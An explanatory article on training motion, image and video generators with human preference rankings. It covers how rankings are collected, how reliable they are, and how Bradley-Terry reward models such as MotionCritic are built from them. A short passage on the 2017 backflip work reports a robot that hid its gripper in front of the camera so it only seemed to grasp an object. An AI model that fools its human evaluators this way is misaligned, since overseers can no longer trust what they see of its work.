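# Human preference rankings as a training signal for generators of movement and art

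## Why generators of movement and images are trained on human rankings

Preference training is a method for improving programs that generate movement, images or video from a written description, called a prompt. The program makes several samples for one prompt, and people called rankers compare them and say which is better. Each comparison gives a preference pair, which is two samples from the same prompt with one marked preferred and the other rejected. Training then makes the generator more likely to produce samples like the preferred ones. Developers use the method for image generators and for text-to-motion models, which turn a prompt into a moving 3D skeleton. In both fields, generators trained to imitate recorded examples still have faults that people see easily and automatic measures often miss.

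### What a generator makes

A computer stores a movement as a table of numbers with one row for each frame. *HY-Motion 1.0* (2025), the report on a text-to-motion model from Tencent, describes a format with 30 frames per second and 201 numbers per frame: three for the body's position in space, six for its orientation, 126 for the rotations of 21 joints and 66 for the positions of 22 joints. A twelve-second clip, the longest in the training data, contains 72,360 numbers. The skeleton has no hands, so the model cannot generate finger gestures.

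HumanML3D, a public dataset used to train many earlier text-to-motion models, stores motion at 20 frames per second, with 263 numbers per frame. *Endowing GPT-4 with a Humanoid Body* (2025) reports that it contains 14,616 motions with 44,970 descriptions. *MixerMDM* (2025) lists the contents of each frame as the speed and height of the root (the pelvis, from which the rest of the skeleton hangs), the positions, velocities and rotations of the joints, and four yes-or-no flags for contact between the feet and the ground. Tencent's team left out the velocities and contact flags because training converged faster without them. None of the 201 numbers in their format directly records whether a foot is on the floor, so a planted foot appears as a joint whose position stays the same from one frame to the next.

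An image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue, so an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels holds about 3.1 million numbers. A video is a sequence of such grids.

Diffusion and flow-matching models, which turn random noise into a sample over many small steps, now dominate text-to-image generation, according to Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*. To train a diffusion model, the developer adds a little noise to a real sample again and again until only noise remains, and a neural network learns to undo the damage. Flow matching draws a straight line instead. If $x_0$ is pure noise and $x_1$ a real movement, the point a fraction $t$ of the way along is

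$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

and the direction of travel is $x_1 - x_0$ throughout. The network receives $x_t$, $t$ and the prompt, and training reduces the squared error between the direction it predicts and the true one. Suppose one number in the table starts as noise at −0.4 and has the value 1.2 in the recording. The direction is 1.6, and a quarter of the way along the number stands at 0. The remaining three quarters add 0.75 × 1.6 = 1.2, which is where it should end. When the finished model generates, there is no recording at the far end: it starts from fresh noise and takes small steps in whatever direction the network predicts. Different noise gives a different movement for the same prompt.

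Token-by-token models generate movement the way a chatbot's language model generates text. One network compresses short stretches of movement into tokens, which are entries from a fixed codebook. A language model then picks one token after another based on the prompt and the tokens so far, and a decoder turns the finished string back into frames. Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2024) used a model of this type, MotionGPT, in *Exploring Text-to-Motion Generation with Human Preference*. Its advantage is that one can compute the exact probability it gives to any string of tokens, which several preference-training methods need. However, rounding a movement to the nearest codebook entries often makes it less smooth, as *HY-Motion 1.0* points out.

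### Where imitation falls short

All these models are trained to produce output statistically similar to their training data, so errors in the data also appear in the output. Tencent's team estimated much of the movement in its training data from ordinary video, and after the first stage of training the model often produced jitter and sliding feet, which are errors one would expect from such estimates.

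Even with clean data, training error is a poor guide to what a viewer notices. If a foot slides two centimetres while it should be bearing weight, the squared error barely changes, but a viewer sees the foot skating. *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* (2024) lists the typical failures as jitter, skating feet, distorted limbs and body parts that pass through each other, and cites research showing that people are sensitive to even slightly unnatural motion. A generated movement can also look natural but fail to match the prompt. Sheng and colleagues attribute models' poor prompt-following to the small size of motion datasets.

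Rules written by hand catch only some faults in generated movement, and nobody has a complete list of such rules. A rule about contact between foot and ground catches foot skating, for example, but not an arm that twists further than an arm can. Measuring the distance to a recorded clip does not help much either, since the recording is only one of many good ways to perform "a person waves".

The standard automatic measure for image generators is FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, which gives the distance of a set of generated samples from real data (lower is closer). The researcher passes both sets through Inception, an image-recognition network that turns each picture into a list of features, and then computes the mean and the covariance of the features in each set. (For movement, a network that reads skeleton data takes Inception's place.) *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional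 Code Distributions* (2026) gives the formula:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the features and $\Sigma$ is their covariance, which describes how widely they spread and how they vary together. The letters $r$ and $g$ mean real and generated, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, FID is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If the real images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the generated images have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.8, FID is 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29.

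Every term in that sum is computed over a set of samples. FID therefore cannot be used to tell which of two movements is better or to find the one clip in a thousand with a broken elbow, so it offers no direct signal for correcting a particular sample.

FID is a coarse summary even for whole sets of images. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) compares a bell curve of mean 0 and variance 1 with a flat distribution between −√3 and √3. Their means and variances are identical, so the distance is exactly zero, although the flat distribution has no extreme values. FID also relies on features from recognition networks, which learn to disregard texture and sharpness because a blurred picture of a dog still shows a dog, whereas people care about both. The formula ignores captions too, so shuffling them among the images would leave FID unchanged. Adding a separate measure of the match between text and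 image does not reliably fix this. *Evaluating Text-to-Image and Text-to-Video Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance* (2025) combined FID with such a measure, CLIPScore, and tuned the mix on one dataset. On a second dataset of human preferences, the mix ranked images correctly only 30% of the time, worse than either measure alone.

Researchers still use FID. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) defends it as a reproducible baseline where large human studies are impractical, but also cites earlier work in which FID rated diffusion models' pictures of faces less favourably than people did. It seems reasonable to use FID to detect a generator that has drifted far from its data, and to have people judge the quality of a given sample.

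### Choosing is easier than making

Ranking movement also takes less time and equipment than recording it. To record a backflip, a studio needs a performer who can do one, a motion-capture system, and specialists to run it and label the result. A ranker can say which of two generated backflips is better in a few seconds. Sheng and colleagues argue that this takes no expertise, although their own rankers agreed well only when all had similar experience with generative models. Hand-made animation is excellent, but it is too expensive and scarce to make up for the shortage of recordings. Judging is easier than making in visual art too, where people who cannot draw still have firm opinions about drawings.

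A comparison shows only which sample is better, not why or by how much. Rankers are also limited to the samples the generator produces. When both of MotionGPT's attempts failed, Sheng's rankers had to skip the pair, so the prompts it handled worst could contribute the least to its training.

### Breeding pictures

People steered image generators by choosing among their outputs long before neural networks made the images. Karl Sims (1991), in *Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics*, took the idea from the biologist Richard Dawkins, whose program let a user breed branching figures. Sims's program showed 20 to 40 pictures at a time, each computed from a formula that gives a colour for every pixel position. The viewer picked one or two, and the program made the next generation by copying their formulas with random changes, such as a new function or a slightly different number, or by crossing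 two of them. Interesting images often took 10 to 40 generations. Adding time as a variable in the formulas let viewers breed animations the same way.

Sims left selection to the viewer because visual success is hard to measure automatically. He also held that there is no single best image to find, because success is a matter of opinion. In a later installation, *Genetic Images*, a supercomputer displayed 16 pictures on an arc of screens, and visitors stood on sensors in front of the ones they wanted to survive, according to the Digital Art Archive.

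A weakness of this interactive evolution is that the person usually tires after 10 to 20 generations. *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) addressed this with a website where anyone could continue breeding a published image from where its maker had stopped. Users published over 7,000 images from more than 140,000 generations. The site also let each user follow a separate branch so that users did not have to agree. Earlier systems had pooled many users' votes to steer one population, and the results tended to be mediocre because tastes conflict. Most visitors to Picbreeder, however, showed little interest in breeding images.

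In all these systems, a choice affected only the offspring of the chosen picture. The program learned nothing general from it, so a person had to choose again in every generation. In 1991, Sims suggested solving this by saving the choices from many sessions and building a system that infers from them what makes an image succeed.

### The backflip

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a system of this kind for movement. In its best-known demonstration, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper was trained to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in a formula.

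A person watched two clips of the robot, each one to two seconds long, and said that one was better, that they were equally good, or that they could not be compared. A tie counted half for each clip, and the researchers discarded the pairs that the person could not compare. They used the answers to train a reward model, a network that gives any sample a single score, to predict which clip the person would prefer. The robot's control network learned by trial and error to raise that score. These steps ran at the same time, so the robot's new behaviour kept supplying new clips. To use the person's time well, the standard set-up trained three reward models and chose the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. The researchers called this method crude, and it made results worse on some tasks.

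The simulated robot Hopper learned to flip, land upright and flip again from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. It went through about 70 hours of simulated experience during training, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the same trick by hand, but the resulting flip was less elegant.

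The evidence for the backflip is a video, and the researchers made the comparisons themselves. Better evidence comes from eight simulated-robot tasks with a known correct reward, which the system never received. After 700 comparisons per task, it performed nearly as well as a system trained on that reward in the ordinary way. Contractors who did not know the method made the comparisons for six of the eight tasks.

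Christiano and colleagues also found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, and that comparisons had to continue during training. In tests with simulated answers, they tried collecting every comparison at the start. The reward model then captured only part of the goal, and in the video game Pong the player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. Human rankings are also limited because a ranker can judge only what the clip shows. One robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to hold it.

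Hopper's movements had to obey the physics of its simulator, but most text-to-motion models output joint positions and rotations directly, with no physics to stop a foot from sliding, so rankers have more errors to catch.

### The process today

Preference training of generators follows the same cycle, with a prompt in place of the robot's task:

1. The generator makes two or more samples for each prompt, starting from different random noise or random seeds.
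2. Rankers pick the best sample or put the samples in order.
3. The developer trains on the answers, either by fitting a reward model and raising its score or by adjusting the generator directly on the preference pairs.
4. The improved generator makes new samples, which rankers can compare in turn.

Preference training is now common among image models. Mannering and colleagues reviewed the technical reports and release posts of the 18 open-weight models (those whose files anyone can download) on the text-to-image leaderboard of the website LMArena in August 2026. Ten had undergone some form of preference training and three had not. The documents were unclear about the other five, including the top-placed Ideogram 4.0. The count leaves out closed commercial models, whose makers may work differently. LMArena ranks models by showing visitors two images and asking which they prefer, so training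 on human rankings prepares a model for much the same test.

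## How people's rankings are collected

To collect human rankings for training a generator, researchers must decide which samples to show people, what to ask about them, whom to ask and which answers to keep. These choices vary widely between datasets. The preferred sample in one dataset is the clip in which the body moves most naturally, in another the clip that best matches the prompt, and in a third the picture someone liked.

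### Samples and prompts

Developers who want to improve a particular generator usually have people rank its own output, since that output contains the errors they hope to remove. Sheng and colleagues used MotionGPT to generate both clips in each pair of their dataset, InstructMotion. When the prompts came from MotionGPT's training data, the two clips were hard to tell apart, which the researchers took as a sign of overfitting, so they had GPT-3.5 write new prompts in a similar style and made the sampling more random. In *HY-Motion 1.0*, Tencent's team generated its pairs with the model after two of its three training stages. *EchoAvatar* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) animates a figure from live speech or music, so it uses audio clips instead of prompts. Its generator made eight candidate movements for each clip.

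A reward model meant to judge many generators needs more variety. MotionPercept, the dataset behind *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions*, has clips from two diffusion models, MDM and FLAME. Each question shows four 2.5-second clips that one model generated from the same prompt with different noise. MDM's prompts were 12 everyday action labels, such as "drink" and "throw", and 40 kinds of aerobic exercise, while FLAME received written descriptions from HumanML3D. MotionPercept leaves out real recordings because they might be so much better than the generated clips that a reward model would learn only to tell the two apart.

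In image research, by contrast, the second Human Preference Dataset, HPD v2, mixes the output of nine generators with ordinary photographs. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) describes this dataset, and *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor, HPDv3. Ma, Shui and colleagues added newer generators, 331,955 images from the commercial generator Midjourney and 57,759 high-quality photographs. They wanted the photographs to mark the upper end of the quality scale, which no generator's output could do. The drawback is that more of the comparisons are lopsided, which also raises the dataset's agreement figures.

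Preference datasets go out of date as generators improve. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, argue that a reward model trained on the short, low-resolution clips of early video generators over-penalises glitches that newer ones no longer produce, and may miss fine detail. For their own reward model, VideoReward, they gave 16,000 prompts to 12 generators and paired the 108,000 videos, always matching videos from different generators. *SkyReels-V2* (2025), a paper on a film generator, makes the same criticism of older data on motion quality. Its developers automated part of their data collection because annotation was so expensive.

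For images, many prompts come from DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts that people typed into an image generator. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, selected 10,000 of them for variety, each with four to nine images, to build the dataset ImageRewardDB. Prompts of this kind lean heavily towards a few styles. Wu and colleagues found the name of the illustrator Greg Rutkowski in about 15% of DiffusionDB and the word "artstation", the name of an art-sharing site, in 28.5%. Because the style words often contradict each other and might confuse rankers, they had ChatGPT rewrite the prompts as plain sentences. One original prompt asked for the goddess Isis as a Renaissance oil painting after two named illustrators, and also for hyperrealism. The rewritten version asks only for a regal depiction of the goddess, so neither the generators nor the rankers knew that somebody had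 wanted an oil painting. (A second example kept the words "digital painting".)

Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, built a website where people typed their own prompts instead of using borrowed ones. The site showed two images. Each time the user chose one, the site replaced the other with a new image, until the user changed the prompt. One user could therefore produce a long run of comparisons between the same favourite image and a series of new ones. According to Wu and colleagues, prompts that occur more than 50 times make up only 4.7% of the distinct prompts in Pick-a-Pic but account for 34.9% of the examples. Kirstain and colleagues gave examples with common prompts less weight when they trained their reward model. Their experiments used 583,747 training examples, and a later release has 851,293 pairs over 58,960 prompts, according to *FestDPO* (2026).

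| Dataset | Source | Samples per question | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MotionPercept | *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* | 4 clips | 18,260 questions, which give 52,563 pairs |
| InstructMotion | Sheng and colleagues | 2 clips | 3,528 pairs, including 1,312 skipped |
| HY-Motion data | *HY-Motion 1.0* | 2 clips | 40,000 pairs, of which the team kept 9,228 |
| Pick-a-Pic, second release | *FestDPO* | 2 images | 851,293 pairs |
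| ImageRewardDB | Xu and colleagues | 4 to 9 images | 136,892 pairs from 8,878 prompts |
| HPD v1 | Ma and colleagues | 4 images | about 25,000 choices |
| HPD v2 | Wu and colleagues | 4 images (9 or 10 in the test set) | 798,090 pairs |
| HPDv3 | Ma and colleagues | 2 images | 1.17 million pairs |
| VideoReward data | Liu and colleagues | 2 videos | 182,000 pairs, each with three answers |

### What the instruction asks

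The MotionPercept team asked rankers to pick the "most natural and reasonable" clip without showing them the prompt, so a graceful jump could beat a clumsy attempt at sitting down even if the prompt was "sit". The guidance showed examples of typical faults to reject, and also of a body tilted past its balance. For FLAME's clips, rankers instead picked the worst of the four. FLAME is steadier than MDM but less varied, so the team expected the bad clip to stand out.

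Sheng's rankers saw the prompt and had to choose the motion that matched it best. Tencent's judges considered both how well each clip followed the prompt and how plausible it looked, then picked one winner. If the character's feet slide in a clip that follows the prompt, and another clip moves smoothly but shows the wrong action, the ranker has to weigh the two faults, and the recorded choice doesn't show how they did so.

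Liu and colleagues asked rankers three questions about every pair of videos, on visual quality, motion quality and match to the prompt. For motion quality, they told rankers to look for continuity between frames, obedience to the laws of physics, and movement that is harmonious and easy to identify. They also told rankers to prefer clear movement and avoid still scenes. A ranker who followed this rule literally would mark down a still scene even when the prompt called for one.

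The instructions for ranking images differ mainly in how much they leave to personal taste. Pick-a-Pic's instruction was "Click the image you personally prefer", as quoted by Mannering and colleagues. ImageRewardDB left the least to taste. Its rankers first scored each image for match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked the images, using a written guide to settle conflicts between the three criteria. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that HPD v2 asked for a ranking based on personal aesthetic appeal, match to the prompt and image quality, with quality taking precedence over the match.

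Rankers for HPDv3 were instructed to consider fineness of detail, text, artistry and aesthetics, among other things, and then "choose the one you prefer". The instructions also included the tip "do not only consider the text and image correlation" and a direction to ignore image size. Somebody following them could reasonably choose a more attractive image over the one that fits the prompt. Wording does change the answers. In an experiment by Mannering and colleagues, rankers favoured attractive faces more strongly when asked about aesthetics than when asked about fidelity.

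### When nobody can choose

A collector can force a choice or let the ranker decline. MotionPercept's rankers could answer "all good" or "all bad" instead of choosing among the four clips, but did so for only 418 of the 18,260 questions, or 2.29%. InstructMotion's rankers skipped 1,312 of 3,528 pairs, or 37%, because neither clip was a reasonable attempt. Only 2,216 pairs therefore contain a choice, fewer than the figure usually given for the dataset's size.

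Part of the gap between 2% and 37% comes from the number of clips. If both clips fail in 37% of pairs, and failures are independent, a single clip fails about 61% of the time. Four clips would then all fail only about 14% of the time. The rest must have other causes, such as different generators and MotionPercept's easier question, since a clip can look natural without doing what the prompt says.

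Ties can be useful data. Kirstain and colleagues tried three versions of their website: four images without ties, two images without ties, and two images with ties. The last gave the best agreement between people and kept users most engaged. They treated a tie as half a preference for each image. Liu and colleagues also kept ties as a third kind of answer, which trained their reward model to give two equally good videos similar scores. However, a tie does not show whether both samples are good or both are bad. MotionPercept has two extra options that record this, but the team excluded questions answered with them from its experiments.

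Other movement researchers removed unclear cases after annotation. Tencent's team kept 9,228 of its 40,000 annotated pairs, about 23%, in which the judges saw a clear winner. Chen and colleagues asked people to pick the best and the least plausible of eight movements, then dropped pairs that did not clearly differ in quality. This filtering gives clean training examples but, like skipping, loses the prompts on which a generator always fails.

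### Who ranks and who checks

Very few people have ranked movement. MotionPercept had 10 rankers and InstructMotion had six, all of them graduate students in computer science. In the acknowledgments of *EchoAvatar*, Chen and colleagues thank two people for evaluating and annotating the generated results.

Pick-a-Pic is much broader, with 6,394 users in its first months. Kirstain and colleagues recruited them through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit, and required a Gmail or Discord login. They banned people who generated sexual or otherwise unsuitable content, ran several copies of the site at once or answered implausibly fast. They also capped each user at 1,000 interactions, and raised this limit from time to time. The dataset has an anonymous identifier for each user, so researchers can follow one person's taste. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026), for example, uses the histories of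 the 631 most active users in the first release. The identifiers do not reveal who the users are, so it is hard to check whose taste the dataset represents.

Pick-a-Pic users also knew what they wanted to see when they wrote their prompts. Kirstain et al. had friends and colleagues judge the same pairs without that knowledge. Their answers scored 68.0% against the users' own choices, with half a point given when only one side called a tie, while random answers scored 56.8%. Paid rankers judging strangers' prompts also lack that knowledge, so their answers are at best a rough guide to what the prompt's writer wanted.

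Most other image datasets rely on paid rankers. Xu and colleagues recruited theirs through a professional annotation company, and most had at least a college education. Inspectors checked every annotation and sent invalid ones back for relabelling. The annotation took two months.

For HPD v2, Wu and colleagues employed 50 rankers and seven checkers. The group included 32 women and 25 men, and 50 of the 57 were under about 35. Applicants ranked 300 groups of images as a test, and the checkers compared each applicant's top choices with their own. Applicants who often disagreed with the checkers could still be hired if they explained their choices well. In all, 61% of applicants were hired. The checkers kept reviewing at least 10% of the work. Wu and colleagues list the rankers as "expert" in a comparison with other datasets, but say none had special training in art appreciation.

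Ma and colleagues used a stricter test for HPDv3. Twenty professional artists first judged 600 pairs of images, with 80% agreement. Each applicant then judged 20 of these pairs, chosen at random, and had to match the artists' answer on at least 16. Somebody guessing would pass about 0.6% of the time, so the test keeps out careless people, but it also keeps out people whose taste differs from the artists'. A careful applicant who agrees with the artists on 70% of pairs would pass only about 24% of the time, and one who agrees on 80% would pass about 63% of the time.

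The people who passed were fairly young. Ma and colleagues report that 88.95% were between 18 and 40, and that the largest group, 38.65%, was between 21 and 30. Women made up 56.13%. Occupations included student, freelancer, artist, teacher and engineer. Ma and colleagues present this profile as an advantage, arguing that such people know current fashion trends and that their answers reflect "the preferences of fashion-conscious consumers". Fashion-conscious consumers are a much narrower group than the word "human" in the dataset's name suggests.

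Between nine and 19 of these rankers judged each pair. Ma and colleagues set an agreement threshold of 90% for the dataset and trained their reward model only on pairs with a confidence of at least 95%. This confidence is not simply the share of votes, since one example pair has a score of 0.98 although only eight of nine rankers agreed. The threshold did not apply to the Midjourney pairs, which rest on a single user's choice, or to the older HPD v2 pairs, which Ma and colleagues selected for reuse with a filtering model trained on a hand-picked set.

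Researchers collecting rankings of movement and video have relied more on a single expert or reviewer. MotionPercept's rankers had to pass a pilot test, and an expert then inspected a random 10% of each batch. If the expert agreed with fewer than 90% of the inspected answers, the rankers redid the whole batch. For VideoReward, three trained rankers judged each pair, and a reviewer made the final decision when they disagreed. Both procedures give consistent labels, but when opinions differ, the label reflects one person's view.

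### What each format tells and costs

An answer can give more information when more answers are possible. A yes-or-no answer gives one bit when both answers are equally likely, and a question with $n$ possible answers gives at most $\log_2 n$ bits, reached when all are equally likely. The table shows this upper limit for each format, the number of preference pairs that follow from one answer, and the number of two-way comparisons a methodical ranker may need to reach that answer.

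| Format | Example | Bits at most | Pairs that follow | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two | HPDv3 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Better of two, with four strengths | InstructMotion | 3.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Best of four | MotionPercept | 2.0 | 3 | 3 |
| Full ranking of four | HPD v2 | 4.6 | 6 | 5 |
| Full ranking of nine | HPD v2 test set | 18.5 | 36 | 19 |
| Best and worst of eight | EchoAvatar | 5.8 | 13 | 10 |
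| Ratings from 1 to 5 for two samples | VideoReward data | 4.6 | 1, or none if equal | none |

Full rankings give the most pairs for the effort, because the ranker reads the prompt once and every comparison contributes to the order, but the pairs are not independent. The 645,090 pairs in the training part of HPD v2 come from 107,515 rankings of four images, each by one person. If that person misjudges one image, up to three pairs are wrong together. The rankings hold at most about 493,000 bits of information, so the pair count overstates the dataset's size relative to one in which people judged every pair separately. Long rankings are probably also less reliable in the middle, where the images are closest in quality.

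Choosing the best of four leaves the order of the other three unrecorded. In practice it is quicker than the table suggests, because a ranker can dismiss an obviously broken clip at a glance. It suits movement well when clips are short. In MotionPercept, all four clips played side by side, so a ranker could watch the whole set in 2.5 seconds. With longer clips or eight candidates, people have to watch several times or rely on memory. Chen and colleagues also used only one of the 13 pairs that follow from naming the best and worst of eight. Each pair therefore required a lot of viewing, but the difference in quality within it was large.

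Rankers can also label how strongly they prefer their choice, which takes little extra effort because they have already made the comparison. In InstructMotion, the 2,216 choices divide into 996 "much better", 607 "better", 497 "slightly better" and 116 "negligibly better/unsure". Without these labels, all the choices would have been recorded as equally strong. The labels depend on the ranker, though, because one person's "better" may be another's "much better".

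Ratings have the same problem to a greater degree, because everyone has to use the scale in the same way for every sample. However, they give an absolute level of quality, whereas a comparison can show that one clip beats another even when both are poor. Ratings also require fewer judgments when there are many generators. With five generators, a ranker gives five ratings per prompt, while comparing every pair takes ten judgments. Tencent's team used 1-to-5 ratings to compare HY-Motion with four other models, although it trained on pairs.

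Liu and colleagues had the same people compare videos and rate each one from 1 to 5, then trained one reward model on the comparisons and another on the ratings. The model trained on comparisons predicted people's choices better at every size of training set. On the main test, with ties left out, it was right 72.6% of the time overall, against 70.2% for the model trained on ratings. The difference was largest for motion quality, at 73.5% against 65.6%, and was under one percentage point for how well the video matched the prompt. Liu and colleagues explain that people can often see a difference between two videos they would rate the same.

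The result supports training on comparisons, particularly for movement. But the two models performed almost equally on a second test, which used videos mostly from older generators. Both tests also consisted of comparisons, which favours a model trained on comparisons.

The number of people who answer each question affects the cost as much as the format does. For two example pairs from HPDv3, rankers took an average of 5.7 and 9.6 seconds to answer, with individual times from just under one second to 23 seconds. At that speed, nine answers for a single pair take between 50 and 90 seconds of paid time. Wu and colleagues instead had one person rank each training group and 10 people rank each of the 400 test groups. This let them cover far more prompts for the same money, but with more errors in each training label.

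### What agreement figures mean

MotionPercept's 10 rankers answered the same 312 questions as a test of consistency and were unanimous on 82.37% of them. Sheng and colleagues report 84% agreement for InstructMotion. For ImageRewardDB, two rankers agreed on only 65.3% of pairs on average. These figures do not justify concluding that people agree more about movement than about pictures.

They measure different things, to begin with. Two people choosing between two images at random would agree half the time, while 10 people choosing at random among six options would almost never be unanimous. Agreement between two rankers also understates how often each is in line with the majority. If each ranker takes the majority's side with probability $p$, two of them agree with probability

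$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

An agreement of 65.3% corresponds to $p \approx 0.78$ if all pairs are equally hard. The InstructMotion figure is also uncertain, because it comes from 42 of just 50 samples, and the true rate could easily be 10 points higher or lower.

Any group of rankers will agree often when the comparison is easy. The clearest evidence comes from the HPD v2 test set, where the same team ranked images from many generators under the same instructions. Agreement was 93.1% when the team compared images from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the much weaker GLIDE, 65.2% for Stable Diffusion 2.0 and its predecessor 1.4, and 61.6% for one pair of weak generators. The rankers were the same in each case, so the higher agreement came from the more obvious difference between the images.

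MotionPercept's questions were mostly of this easy kind. Rankers had a list of faults to look for and no prompt to interpret, and many clips were visibly broken. The team also reports that any two rankers agreed about 90% of the time. If that is the average, the unanimous questions account for 82 of those 90 percentage points, and two rankers agreed only about 43% of the time on the rest. These figures are consistent with most questions being obvious and trained rankers differing widely on a small group of others.

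Ma and colleagues report an average agreement between rankers of 76.5% for HPDv3, against 59.9% for HPD v2, and take this as proof that they built the better dataset. But they added fine photographs and images from modern generators to a set that still included images from very weak ones, so more of the pairs had an obvious winner. Their entry test also selected people who judged as the 20 artists did. Their procedure may well be better, but a fair comparison would have both groups of rankers judge the same pairs.

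High agreement can also come from rankers who resemble each other. Sheng's rankers were all computer science students familiar with generative models, so their 84% agreement may not hold among dancers, animators or the general public. Xu and colleagues tested their reward model on prompts from the rankers who agreed most with the researchers, which makes the test labels more consistent but also closer to the researchers' taste. Discarding pairs on which people disagree has a similar effect, which is a particular problem for art, where disagreement may reflect real differences in taste.

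A reward model can be tested on people whose answers were not in its training data. The MotionPercept team did this by splitting its data by ranker instead of at random. Accuracy on MDM's clips fell from about 85% with the random split to about 80%, which the team attributes to differences between the rankers. All 10 rankers had studied the same guidelines and passed the same pilot test, so the drop could well be larger for viewers without that training.

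## How rankings become a score

Rankings cover only the samples that people saw. To judge new samples, developers train a reward model on the rankings, usually with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model gives every sample a score $s$. It turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers sample A to sample B:

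$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. If clip A has a score of 1.2 and clip B has 0.2, the difference is 1 and the probability that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73%. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

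The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would also give 73%, so a score means nothing on its own. Rankers also compare only samples made from the same prompt, so training never directly determines how a good walk should score against a good throw.

Nobody knows the scores in advance. The reward model computes them from the sample, usually together with its prompt, and training adjusts the model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a pair in which the ranker preferred sample $w$ and rejected sample $l$, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

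$$L = -\log \sigma(s_w - s_l)$$

With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 if the ranker chose A and 1.31 if the ranker chose B. A network that gave both clips the same score would have a loss of 0.69 either way. The size of the gradient for each score, which determines how strongly training adjusts it, is one minus the probability that the model gave to the ranker's choice. It is 0.27 if the ranker chose A and 0.73 if the ranker chose B. Pairs that the network gets wrong therefore affect training the most, but the others still have some effect.

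### Choices among more than two samples

Picking A as the best of four clips yields three preference pairs: A over B, A over C and A over D. A full ranking in the order A, B, C, D adds B over C, B over D and C over D, which makes six. A full ranking of $k$ samples yields $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, and the loss is the average over all of them.

The Plackett-Luce model instead treats a ranking as a whole. It describes the ranker as picking the best of all the samples, then the best of those that remain, and so on:

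$$P(1 \succ 2 \succ \dots \succ k) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=i}^{k} e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose clips C and D have scores of −0.3 and −0.8. The values of $e^s$ for the four clips are 3.32, 1.22, 0.74 and 0.45, which add up to 5.73. The probability that A comes first is 3.32/5.73, or 58%. B then has a 51% chance of being the best of the remaining three, and C has a 62% chance of beating D. Multiplying these three probabilities gives an 18% chance of the order A, B, C, D, compared with 4% if the ranker ordered the clips at random and 0.3% for the exact reverse. With only two samples, the formula is the same as Bradley-Terry. If the ranker picks only the best of four, the formula uses just the first probability.

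Splitting a ranking into pairs is an approximation. The six pair probabilities in this example multiply to 15% instead of 18% because the calculation treats the pairs as separate answers that could contradict each other. Developers mostly accept this approximation. Xu and colleagues split rankings of four to nine images into pairs to train ImageReward, and the MotionPercept team did the same with its "best of four" answers.

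### MotionCritic, a reward model for movement

*Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* describes MotionCritic, the reward model that the MotionPercept team trained on its rankings. MotionCritic takes in a clip of 60 frames, or 2.5 seconds. Each frame consists of 75 numbers, which give the rotations of 24 joints and the position of the body. The input does not include the prompt, which the rankers did not see either. A transformer (the type of network behind chatbots) processes the movement, the model averages the result over time, and a small final network turns the average into a single score.

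The team trained the network from scratch with the Bradley-Terry loss on 46,740 pairs, all from the generator MDM, and kept 5,823 more for testing. MotionCritic gave the preferred clip the higher score in 85.07% of the test pairs. The team also tried 13 older measures of movement quality. The table shows how often MotionCritic and some of these measures agreed with people. Guessing would give 50%.

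| Measure | What it uses | MDM clips | FLAME clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| MotionCritic | Human rankings | 85.07% | 81.43% |
| Person-ground contact | Rule about touching the ground | 71.78% | 69.82% |
| Jerk | Abrupt changes in acceleration | 65.48% | 65.84% |
| Physical foot contact | Rule linking foot contact to the body's acceleration | 64.79% | 66.00% |
| Acceleration | How quickly speed changes | 64.26% | 66.67% |
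| Joint error | Distance from a recorded clip | 62.73% | 58.37% |
| MoBERT | Human ratings of 1,400 motions | 49.40% | 52.40% |

Adding four of the rule-based measures to MotionCritic hardly improved its accuracy. On part of the test set, a small network that combined all five was right 85.17% of the time, against 84.96% for MotionCritic alone. MotionCritic had apparently already learned most of what those measures check. Accuracy varied by action, from 94.2% for walking to 78.3% for eating.

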